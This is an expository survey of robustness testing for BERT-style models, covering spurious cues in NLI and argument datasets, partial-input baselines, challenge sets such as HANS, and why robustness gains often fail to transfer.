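# Adversarial and stress tests of BERT-style language models, and why robustness gains often do not transfer

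## What BERT is, what the tests measure, and what it means for a gain to transfer

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network for processing text that Google released in October 2018. It learns general patterns of English from unlabelled text, and others can then train it further, with little computation, for a particular task such as judging whether a film review is favourable (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018).

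Within three years of BERT's release, its successors had matched or passed the estimated human scores on several standard benchmarks of language understanding. Meanwhile, researchers built tests on which these models did much worse, traced part of the benchmark success to accidental patterns in the data, and published remedies. A remedy typically raised the score on one such test. It is harder to tell whether it improved anything else, and the answer depends a good deal on how one measures improvement.

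### Pretraining and fine-tuning

BERT is a transformer, a stack of layers that operate on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a list of 30,000. Each layer recomputes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token as a weighted combination of the vectors of all the tokens in the input. The weights, known as attention, depend on the tokens themselves. BERT's layers use the tokens on both sides of each token, whereas OpenAI's GPT, the most similar model at the time, used only those to the left. The base version of BERT has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million adjustable parameters. The large version has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and 340 million parameters.

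Pretraining consists mostly of fill-in-the-blank exercises. Devlin and colleagues took about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, and a program picked 15% of the tokens at random for the model to predict. If the program picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", it replaces the word with a mask symbol 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word ("my dog is apple") 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged 10% of the time. It varies the treatment because the mask symbol never appears in the later tasks, and a model trained to predict only masked words would be poorly prepared for ordinary text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct words more probable. In a second exercise, the model predicts whether one passage followed another in the source text. In half the cases it did, and in the other half the program picked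 the second passage at random from elsewhere.

Fine-tuning adapts this general model to a single task. Every input begins with a special token, whose vector after the last layer, $C$, serves as a summary of the whole input. Fine-tuning adds one new layer, a matrix $W$ with a row for each possible label, and computes $\mathrm{softmax}(CW^\top)$, which gives each label a probability. With three labels, the base model gains 3 × 768 = 2,304 new parameters, which start at random values. Training on labelled examples then adjusts these and all 110 million existing parameters together. Each fine-tuning experiment in the BERT paper takes at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors, which presumably helps explain why so many groups went on to test and modify BERT.

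Two relatives of BERT appear often in robustness research. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) kept BERT's architecture but trained it for longer, in bigger batches and on longer passages, with 160 gigabytes of text instead of 16. It also dropped the two-passage exercise and drew a new masking pattern each time a passage was used. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gave each word separate vectors for its content and relative position, computed attention from both, and added the word's absolute position only just before the final prediction. A later version, *DeBERTaV3* (2021), replaced the fill-in exercise with one in which the main model has to detect words swapped by a smaller network.

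### The tasks

Most work on shortcuts concerns natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). BERT takes the two sentences as one sequence with a separator between them, so its representation of a word in the hypothesis can depend on words in the premise.

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which has 570,152 sentence pairs built from photo captions. Paid online workers saw a caption without the photo, and each wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment, "Some puppies are running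 to catch a stick" as neutral and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure with premises from ten kinds of text, including telephone conversations, government documents and fiction. Their corpus, MultiNLI (or MNLI), has 433,000 pairs. One pair has the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". Its official label is neutral, but one of the four people who checked it chose entailment. Where several people judged the same pair, these corpora use the majority label, so a perfect score is not quite a meaningful target.

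Paraphrase identification is a two-label task, usually trained on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which has about 364,000 training pairs of questions from the website Quora. The model has to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. In an invented example, "How can I learn to swim as an adult?" matches "What is the best way for a grown-up to learn swimming?" but not "What is the best way to teach a grown-up swimming?" In QQP, 63% of the pairs do not match. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines QQP and MNLI with seven other datasets in one benchmark, whose leaderboard recorded much of the progress after BERT.

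The standard dataset for reading comprehension is SQuAD (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Workers wrote 107,785 questions about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlighted each answer in the passage. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". Fine-tuning BERT for this task requires only two new vectors, $S$ for the start of an answer and $E$ for its end. The score of a candidate answer running from word $i$ to word $j$ is $S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j$, where $T_i$ is BERT's final vector for word $i$, and the model chooses the highest-scoring stretch. In this first version of the task, the model therefore always chooses some stretch, even when the passage contains no answer. The usual measure is F1, which gives partial credit when the chosen stretch shares some words with the human answer.

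### How one word can give away a label

Consider an invented NLI dataset whose author, asked for a definitely false sentence, took the easy way out each time and negated something.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A man is playing a guitar in the street. | Someone is making music. | entailment |
| A man is playing a guitar in the street. | The man is earning money. | neutral |
| A man is playing a guitar in the street. | The man is not playing anything. | contradiction |
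| A woman is reading on a train. | A woman is on a train. | entailment |
| A woman is reading on a train. | The woman is going to work. | neutral |
| A woman is reading on a train. | The woman is not reading. | contradiction |

Here "not" predicts contradiction perfectly, so a model can pick out the contradictions from that word alone. The cue is spurious because a hypothesis containing "not" doesn't have to contradict its premise. For example, "The shop is closed" entails "The shop is not open". The link is weaker in real data. Williams and colleagues print six randomly chosen pairs from MNLI; both contradictions have a negated hypothesis, but so does one of the three neutral pairs. Six pairs are too few to prove anything by themselves, but Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) recount in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* that by 2018 several groups had found that hypotheses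 in SNLI and MNLI contain cues to their own labels.

In a larger version of the invented dataset, with 3,000 pairs and 1,000 per label, the cue is imperfect. The word "not" occurs in 600 of the contradictions, 50 of the entailments and 50 of the neutral pairs. Model A predicts "contradiction" whenever a pair contains "not" and classifies every other pair correctly from the meaning of its two sentences. It gets 2,900 pairs right, or 97%. Model B always uses the meaning but misclassifies one pair in thirty at random, so it also gets 97%. A held-out test set from the same source has "not" in the same proportions, so the two models tie there as well.

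The in-distribution score therefore does not distinguish the two models. An analyst who already suspected "not" could sort A's errors by word and see that they all contain it, but in a test of 300 pairs that means spotting a pattern in ten errors. If the cue predicts the label perfectly, as in the table, there are no errors to sort. The models' scores differ on examples where the cue appears with a different label. On 300 new pairs like the one about the closed shop, where the hypothesis contains "not" and the label is entailment, A scores zero and B still scores about 97%.

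A simpler check uses only the data. A partial-input baseline is a model that receives only part of each example, in NLI usually the hypothesis. In the dataset of 3,000 pairs, such a model could answer "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not" and "entailment" otherwise, and it would be right 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Wang and colleagues audited the hand-written diagnostic examples in GLUE this way. A high score shows that the hypothesis contains clues to the answer, but not whether a model that receives the whole pair uses them.

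### Four kinds of test

*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) compares four ways of testing robustness. The simplest is to take test examples from a new source of text, which exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on that text. MNLI includes such a test. Its training data covers only five of its ten genres; the "matched" test examples come from those five, and the "mismatched" ones from the other five. The mismatched examples have new topics and styles, but the same pool of workers wrote the hypotheses under much the same instructions. The word "not" therefore probably predicts contradiction about as well in the mismatched half, and a model that relies on it could still do well there.

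A challenge set leaves less to luck, since its builders start from a suspicion and write examples on which the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. HANS, for instance, targets the habit of inferring entailment from shared words. Potts (2020), in *Adversarial testing*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, shows an example from the stress tests of Naik and colleagues that targets negation. The premise is "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history", and to a hypothesis that follows from it the builders attached the words "and false is not true". The addition changes nothing about the entailment, but a model like A would switch to "contradiction". Potts also raises the question of blame. If the training data never paired "not" with an entailment, the fault may lie with the data and not with the model. (He calls such tests adversarial, as many papers do, although no attack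 takes place.)

An adversarial attack, in the narrower sense, is a search against one model. It starts from an example that the model answers correctly and tries edits, such as replacing a word with a near-synonym or introducing a typing error, until the model's answer changes. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of correctly answered examples for which the search finds such an edit. Each model is therefore tested on its own set of edited examples, whereas a challenge set is the same for every model. The method also assumes that the edit doesn't change the right answer. With images this is easy, because an attacker can add noise too faint to notice. Gupta and colleagues point out that text is harder, because the word nearest to the original in a model's vector space may mean something else.

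Contrast sets, which are groups of minimally different examples, reverse that assumption because a small edit changes the right answer. If the guitarist's premise becomes "A man is carrying a guitar in the street", then "Someone is making music" is neutral instead of entailed. Gardner and colleagues, who proposed contrast sets in 2020, measure consistency, which is how often a model answers every example in a set correctly and is stricter than accuracy. If errors are independent, a model that is right 90% of the time gets all four examples in a set right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so a gap between accuracy and consistency is not by itself evidence of a shortcut.

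Some test suites mix these designs. CheckList (Ribeiro et al., 2020) combines simple examples that each test a single skill, such as handling negation, with edits that should leave the answer unchanged and edits that should change it.

### What it means for a gain to transfer

A robustness gain is an improvement over the ordinarily fine-tuned model on a challenge set, an out-of-distribution test or an attack. For a fair comparison, both models should start from the same pretrained network, and their training data should differ only where the remedy changes it.

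A gain in this sense can be real but of little use. Suppose someone repairs model A by teaching it only to answer "entailment" whenever "not" appears. Its score on the 300 pairs like the one about the closed shop rises from zero to 100%, but its score on the original 3,000 pairs falls from 97% to 78%, because it now gets all 600 negated contradictions wrong. This loss would be easy to see if anyone reported the score on the original pairs. Other failures to transfer are harder to see, and they can occur across five things.

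First, a gain on one test set may not transfer to another. A model may stop relying on the word "not" but still rely on how many words the premise and hypothesis share, so that it improves on a negation test but not on HANS. The repair may also strengthen the model's reliance on shared words, since a model that can no longer use one cue may depend more on those that remain. Checking for this requires running the repaired model on tests that were not used to design the repair.

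The same problem is worse with attacks, because an attacker can adapt. Training on examples in which a program has swapped words for synonyms may protect a model against that program and its word list, but not against typing errors or a different list. The result also depends on whether researchers test the retrained model on the edited sentences that fooled the old one or search for new edits that fool the retrained model. The old sentences are an easier test because they were selected to fool the old model.

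A gain may also fail to transfer to a model trained on different data. Many remedies require researchers to identify the cue in advance, and cues differ between datasets. A method that suppresses hypothesis-only cues in MNLI has no obvious counterpart in QQP, where the two questions play the same role. SNLI and MNLI share a task and a way of collecting examples, but a setting tuned on one may still be wrong for the other.

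Differences between runs are easier to overlook. A run is one fine-tuning with one random seed, which fixes the order of the training examples and the starting values of the added layer (the 2,304 numbers in the example above). If "not" and the actual meaning both account for the training labels, the training data don't favor either, and the seed could determine which one a model uses. A remedy that beats ordinary fine-tuning in a single run may therefore just have had a better seed. Picking the best of several runs by in-distribution score, as Devlin and colleagues did for BERT-large on GLUE, doesn't solve this, because that score doesn't distinguish model A from model B. Showing that the remedy helped requires several runs with it and several without, and a difference between the two averages that is large compared with the spread within each group.

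Finally, a remedy that makes one model more robust may not help a larger or better pretrained model. The remedy may fail on the second model, or that model may already do well on the test without it, leaving little to gain. Only the second model's score without the remedy distinguishes the two cases, and a paper that reports results for BERT-base alone cannot address either. Gupta and colleagues, citing a 2022 complaint by Bowman, note that researchers still used the 2018 BERT-base as a baseline even though they could by then fine-tune larger and better pretrained models on a single graphics processor.

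## Argument comprehension: BERT's 77% and the words that explained it

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, fine-tuned BERT-large on a test of whether a reader can follow an argument. The best run got 77% of the items right, while people with no training in the task averaged 79.8%. Niven and Kao found this suspicious because the items require world knowledge that nobody had supplied, so they looked for another explanation.

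### Choosing a warrant

The test is the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT), which Habernal and colleagues published in 2018. Each item gives a claim and a reason for it, and the model has to pick the warrant, the (usually unspoken) assumption that connects the two. In one item, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The candidate warrants are "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" and "All other search engines redirect to Google". The reason supports the claim under the first warrant, but under the second, people end up at Google whatever they choose, so the reason supports the opposite claim. Every wrong warrant in the dataset reverses the conclusion in this way.

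BERT scores each of the two warrants separately, reading it together with the reason and the claim, and picks the one with the higher score. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and only one system in a 2018 competition on the task got above 60%.

BERT's 77% was the best of 20 runs. ARCT has only 1,210 training items, and in 5 of the 20 runs BERT failed to train and scored close to chance. The median run scored 71.2%, almost nine points below the untrained people, compared with almost three for the best run. The median was also about the same as the 71.1% average of GIST, which won the 2018 competition. BERT's typical result was therefore less surprising than its best one, but still far above chance.

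### How much one word is worth

Niven and Kao examined the items that were easy for BERT across several runs and found that it was exploiting particular words in the warrants, especially "not". They defined three quantities to measure the usefulness of such a cue. The applicability $\alpha_k$ of a cue $k$ is the number of items in which the cue occurs in one warrant but not the other. Its productivity $\pi_k$ is the share of those items in which the warrant containing the cue is correct. Its coverage is $\xi_k = \alpha_k / n$, where $n$ is the number of items in the dataset. With two warrants to choose from, a cue is useful if its productivity is above 50%.

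A model that picks the warrant with "not" wherever the cue applies, and guesses elsewhere, has an expected accuracy of $\xi_k \pi_k + (1 - \xi_k)/2$. The last column of the table gives this accuracy, calculated from Niven and Kao's counts.

| Part of ARCT | Productivity of "not" | Coverage of "not" | Accuracy from "not" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 65% | 66% | 60% |
| Validation | 62% | 44% | 55% |
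| Test | 52% | 77% | 51.5% |
| All | 61% | 64% | 57% |

On the test set, relying on the most productive word Niven and Kao found would beat guessing by a point and a half, which can't explain 77% accuracy, or even 71%. They treat "not" as one cue among many. Others include common words such as "is", "do" and "are", and pairs such as "will not" and "cannot". They did not count anything longer than a pair. They also found that BERT relied less on "not" in its easy items than two simpler models did in theirs. BERT had apparently learned when to ignore the word and use something else, but the counts don't show what it used instead.

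### Warrants without an argument

A partial-input baseline doesn't require a list of the cues. Niven and Kao fine-tuned BERT on the warrants alone, with no argument to match them to, and then on the warrants plus either the reason or the claim.

| Input | Median run | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 71.2% | 77.0% |
| Warrants only | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| Reason and warrants | 57.4% | 75.0% |
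| Claim and warrants | 50.3% | 73.2% |

"Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" argues, based on BERT's best runs, that statistical cues account for the whole 77%. BERT reaches 71% with the warrants alone. Adding just the reason gains four points and adding just the claim gains two, and the paper sums these to get 77%.

The sum takes the best run for each type of input and assumes that the gains add up. With medians, adding the reason to the warrants lowers accuracy by 10 points and adding the claim lowers it by 17, so the same sum would predict 40% for the full input, which is worse than guessing. Many of the runs that added only one of these parts probably failed to train. The medians still support a weaker conclusion, that a model can get over four fifths of BERT's usual advantage over chance without seeing the reason or the claim. The median run is 17.5 points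 above chance on warrants alone and 21.2 points above it on the full input.

This doesn't show that the model chooses by counting words. In the Google item, the correct warrant is true and the wrong one is false, so anyone who knows a little about search engines could pick the right one without reading the argument. If many items are like this, a warrants-only model could do well by using knowledge of the world, which would be more impressive than spotting "not" but still wouldn't be argument comprehension.

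### The mirrored test

Niven and Kao's better evidence comes from a new version of the dataset. Because the wrong warrant always supports the opposite claim, they could negate the claim and swap the labels of the warrants. When the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", with the same reason as before, the correct warrant is "All other search engines redirect to Google". The new dataset contains both the original and the negated version of each item, so every warrant is right once and wrong once. A model that ignores the claim therefore gets exactly half of the items right, whether it relies on the word "not" or on which warrant is true.

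The researchers first took models trained on the original data and tested them on the mirrored set. The models did worse than chance, which the researchers attributed to overfitting on the original cues. They then trained BERT from scratch on mirrored data. Its mean accuracy was 50.4%, and its best run reached 53.3%. They conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension".

The experiment with the original training data bears most directly on the 77%, since it tests models trained on the same items that produced that result. What they learned did not transfer to the same arguments with the claim reversed. Unfortunately, Niven and Kao give no figures for this experiment. Training on mirrored data instead tests whether BERT can learn the task from this dataset once the cues are gone. It couldn't, but the dataset is tiny and consists of near-identical pairs with opposite answers.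 Habernal and colleagues had already trained simpler models on a mirrored training set, with the same result, and suspected that the similarity of the items made the problem too hard.

Mirroring also doesn't remove every possible cue. It balances the warrants, but not the combinations of claim and warrant. Suppose a model could recognise the negated claims, perhaps because some of them sound awkward. It could then pick the warrant containing "not" for original claims and the warrant without it for negated claims. Both rules would be right 61% of the time where they apply, so the model would be back at 57% overall without understanding the arguments. A score somewhat above 50% on the mirrored set would therefore need the same scrutiny as the original 77%.

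Niven and Kao had seen a hint of the problem a year earlier. Their entry in the 2018 competition, *NLITrans at SemEval-2018 Task 12* (2018), lost so little accuracy in a similar partial-input experiment that they wondered whether it was learning the intended task.

### Hypothesis-only models

Two groups had meanwhile applied the same kind of check to NLI. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier using only the words and word pairs in the hypothesis. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MNLI it got 53.9% on the matched half and 52.3% on the mismatched half, so the cues worked almost as well when the premises came from new genres.

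Some of the cues seem to come from the instructions, which showed SNLI's workers sample answers about two dogs in a field. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailments, which matches the sample phrase "animals outdoors". Clauses that give a purpose, like the sample's "to catch a stick", are typical of neutral hypotheses. Contradictions often contain "nobody" or "no". They also often mention sleeping, which rules out nearly any activity in a photo, and cats, presumably because so many of the photos show dogs. Length is another cue, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral.

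Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested a neural hypothesis-only model on ten NLI datasets. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, by the widest margin on SNLI, where it scored 69.0%. It scored 86.6% on a dataset that a program generated from annotations of word meaning, higher than the best published result for models given both sentences (80.6%). On the other four datasets, it gave the most common label every time.

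Gururangan and colleagues tested whether models that see both sentences use these cues by splitting the test sets into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers infer that the models rely heavily on cues. However, the hypothesis-only classifier scores 0% on the hard examples by construction, so a model that gets 72.7% of them right must be using a lot of information that the classifier can't use.

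Deleting the easy examples from the training data does not help much. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing all contradictions containing "no" makes "no" a sign that a pair is *not* a contradiction. They prefer to balance each cue across the labels, as mirroring does for ARCT.

### What a partial-input score can prove

A low score from a partial-input baseline does not show that a dataset is free of cues. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) constructed a counterexample in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. They added a meaningless code word to each premise (A, C or E) and another to each hypothesis (B, D or F), and the two together gave away the label.

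| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so a code word is useless to a model given only one of the sentences. With both sentences, a model can get every example right from the code words alone, without understanding the text. The possible cue in the mirrored ARCT data has the same structure, because the meaning of "not" in the warrant depends on the claim.

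Feng and colleagues also looked for such patterns in SNLI. A BERT model given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding one word, the last noun of the premise, raised the score to 74.6%, which means the model solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only version got wrong. It correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction when the extra word was "camera". The training data contains several captions in which a child smiles at a camera, paired with hypotheses in which the child cries. Feng and colleagues count this as a spurious cue because the word looks useless to a person. I'm not sure it is useless, because children do tend to smile at cameras, which makes "camera" weak but real evidence about the scene. The distinction between a spurious cue and background knowledge is partly a matter of judgement.

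Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, examined the opposite inference, that a high partial-input score means a model with access to the full input ignores the premise. They chose SNLI examples whose labels a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-based model had predicted correctly, and rewrote each premise by hand so that the label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox through a green field. In the new premise, the girl sits on an ox that is carrying her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is entailed. A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would still predict contradiction, which is now incorrect.

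RoBERTa, fine-tuned in the usual way on full SNLI pairs, labeled most of the edited examples correctly. It averaged 73% across the six possible changes of label, with 50 examples for each, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. Its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the changes but only 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment. In a related task, where a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, RoBERTa got about 75% of another 300 edited examples right.

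Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is only a warning sign. That seems right, though the paper's title is stronger than the results justify. RoBERTa clearly used the premise, but an 18-point drop is consistent with some reliance on the hypothesis, and 42% is poor. The drop could also reflect the style of the hand-written premises or disputed labels. Testing RoBERTa on premises edited in the same style *without* changing the label would help separate these explanations.

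Later work has moved towards editing the cue itself. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests language models that judge where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. It moves a suspected cue within the record of the attempt but leaves the error in place, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue.

### Data written by language models

Language models can leave stronger artifacts in their data than SNLI's hurried crowdworkers did. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B nearly the same instructions as SNLI's workers and had each model write hypotheses for a third of the SNLI training premises. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on the human-written hypotheses.

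The language models repeated themselves far more than people do. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs over 10,000 times in GPT-4's roughly 134,000 training pairs, typically to contradict what the people in the photo were doing. A simple classifier using only ten words scored more than 60% on each of the generated datasets, while on SNLI ten words barely improved on always guessing the most common label. Some of the cues again match the example in the instructions. Proebsting and Poliak also checked 300 of GPT-4's pairs by hand and agreed with 94% of the labels, slightly more than for SNLI, so checking labels one by one would not have revealed the problem. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may vary their sentences more, but anyone who generates training data can easily run the same test.

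### Answering without the question

The equivalent of the warrants-only test for a multiple-choice benchmark is to hide the question and show only the options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) did this with 12 large language models on three benchmarks of school, college and graduate questions. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% of the school science questions right without seeing them. Reasoning in writing before answering significantly raised scores in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the question, but in only 15 when they didn't.

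The models' written reasoning is evidence that BERT could not provide. In 180 samples, Balepur and colleagues found some shallow tricks, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or inferred the question. When they tried to reconstruct the question and answered correctly, their guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they answered incorrectly. The reasoning may not faithfully describe how a model reached its answer, and the models may have seen some questions in training, although none of the guesses was an exact copy. Still, a high options-only score may now reflect knowledge and inference more than the kind of word cues that explained BERT's score.

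Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, build this distinction into a tool for auditing benchmarks. The tool flags a shortcut only if models choose the right option without the question *and* fail to reconstruct the question. The paper also finds that repairing a benchmark can introduce new flaws. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a popular benchmark, adds options that a language model wrote as wrong answers. These lower scores as intended, but some are implausible and others are correct.

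Filtering out guessable questions has a different problem, which is that another model may still be able to guess the ones that remain. Ovcharov (2026), in the single-author preprint *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, uses 11,990 four-option questions from the exam for Ukrainian appeal-court judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw only the options for each question, in eight random orders. Ovcharov discarded the questions that Haiku answered correctly at least five times, which left 8,128. On these, Haiku's options-only score was 20.4%, below the 25% expected by chance. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5%.

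Scores like these need to be corrected for models' tendency to favor certain answer positions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the filtered questions, apparently above chance, but it answered "A" 92% of the time, and A was correct in 29% of the questions. Ovcharov therefore calculates the score each model would get from this tendency alone and subtracts that baseline. Llama scored half a point above its baseline and GPT-5.6 scored 26.5 points above. Of 18 models that took no part in the filtering, four scored well above their baselines, and the others were within about three points of theirs.

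The questions had been public since July 2024, so the strongest models could have memorised them. Ovcharov tested two of the four by hiding a wrong option and asking them to reproduce it, since the wording of a wrong option can't be worked out from the law. They sometimes succeeded, but they were no better at answering those items without the question than the other items. Legal knowledge is a likelier explanation for at least some of the excess. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and the options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Only the first matches the wording of the Ukrainian civil code, so a model that knows the code can find the answer without the question.

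## HANS: inference by word overlap

The cues in ARCT and SNLI were words that predicted a label, and a model that saw only part of each example could find them. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether models predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise. Unlike the earlier cues, this shortcut requires comparing the two sentences. The paper's challenge set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), contains 15,000 sentence pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and BERT got most of them wrong.

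### Three versions of the shortcut

The broadest version is the lexical overlap heuristic, which treats a premise as entailing any sentence made from its words, in any order. The subsequence heuristic limits this to unbroken runs of words from the premise, and the constituent heuristic narrows it further to runs that are complete grammatical units, such as clauses. All three heuristics predict entailment for every pair in this table of examples from McCoy and colleagues.

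| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. | The actor advised the lawyer. | entailment |
| Lexical overlap | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. | non-entailment |
| Subsequence | The artist and the student called the judge. | The student called the judge. | entailment |
| Subsequence | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. | non-entailment |
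| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. | The actor slept. | entailment |
| Constituent | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | non-entailment |

(Strictly, each heuristic covers only the pairs in its own rows and the rows below, since "The lawyer visited the doctors" is not a run of words from its premise.)

Training on MNLI favors these rules because they are usually right where they apply. Among MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right in 89% of those cases. The counts are 1,274 to 72 for subsequences and 1,004 to 58 for constituents, or about 95% for each. In 133 of the 261 counterexamples to lexical overlap, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those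 with a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else, so they are weak evidence against it. The other 128 counterexamples, about one in every 3,000 training pairs, include the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

### How HANS works

A program generated HANS from 30 templates. One template combines a noun, a preposition, a second noun and a verb into premises like "The lawyer by the actor ran", with the end of the premise, "The actor ran", as the hypothesis. Each heuristic has five templates on which it succeeds and five on which it fails. Each template produced 1,000 pairs, for 10,000 per heuristic and 30,000 in all. The premise entails the hypothesis in half of the pairs.

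Templates let McCoy and colleagues control properties that vary in natural sentences. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, to avoid hypotheses like "The book read the student", which a model could reject merely for being absurd. To judge some pairs, a model must know that a verb can introduce a clause. For instance, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer". For these pairs, the researchers used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each construction the pair requires.

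HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, while a model trained on MNLI chooses among three. McCoy and colleagues take the model's most probable label and count both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment. They merged the two because it is often unclear which applies. For example, if the premise is "The actor was helped by the judge", the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" could be neutral, because the actor may also have helped the judge. But someone who says the premise usually implies that he didn't, which would make the hypothesis a contradiction.

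The overall score on HANS can be badly misleading, because a model scores exactly 50% whether it always answers "entailment" or never does. In *Improving Natural Language Inference with a Pretrained Parser*, Pang, Lin and Smith (2019) trained BERT and an older model, ESIM, on a small dataset made from science exam questions. The two models got similar overall scores on HANS but disagreed on most of the test. BERT scored 50.2%, with at least 99% on the entailed pairs for each heuristic and about 1% or less on the non-entailed pairs. ESIM scored 51.3%, with 10% to 15% on the entailed pairs and 88% to 94% on the non-entailed pairs.

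### The original results

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, and SPINN combines words according to each sentence's grammatical tree. BERT-base is the only one with extensive pretraining. Each pair in the table gives the accuracy on entailed examples, then on non-entailed ones. The last column is the average of the six accuracies.

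| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% / 1% | 100% / 2% | 97% / 3% | 50% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% / 1% | 100% / 2% | 99% / 1% | 50% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% / 2% | 96% / 6% | 93% / 11% | 51% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% / 16% | 99% / 4% | 98% / 16% | 55% |

BERT's 16% scores come from a few templates. In half of the pairs like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran", it correctly judged that the first sentence does not entail the second. It also recognised that "Because the banker ran" entails "The banker ran", so it had learned something about those conjunctions. Its 39% on a template with "and" is less impressive, because BERT also rejected 23% of the entailed pairs in the matching template. It scored 0% on sentences that swap subject and object.

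Online workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76%, compared with 92% for the same population on MNLI. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. The workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so, unlike the models, they were apparently not following the heuristics.

Newer experiments with the same model give similar results. In *UNMASK* (2026), ordinarily trained BERT averages 52% on HANS over three runs. On the non-entailed pairs, it averages 10%, 1% and 5% for the three heuristics. The 10% average has a standard deviation of 10 points, and *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) also documents this kind of variation between runs.

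### Data or model?

McCoy and colleagues attributed the failures mostly to MNLI. Earlier work had found that BERT is good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. They thought fine-tuning on a comparatively small dataset was unlikely to have destroyed this ability, and that BERT more likely had not learned from MNLI that the difference matters for inference. Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data removed most of the errors, which shows at least that BERT can represent the distinctions. The model also matters, since SPINN did somewhat better than DA and ESIM on two of the heuristics with the same training data.

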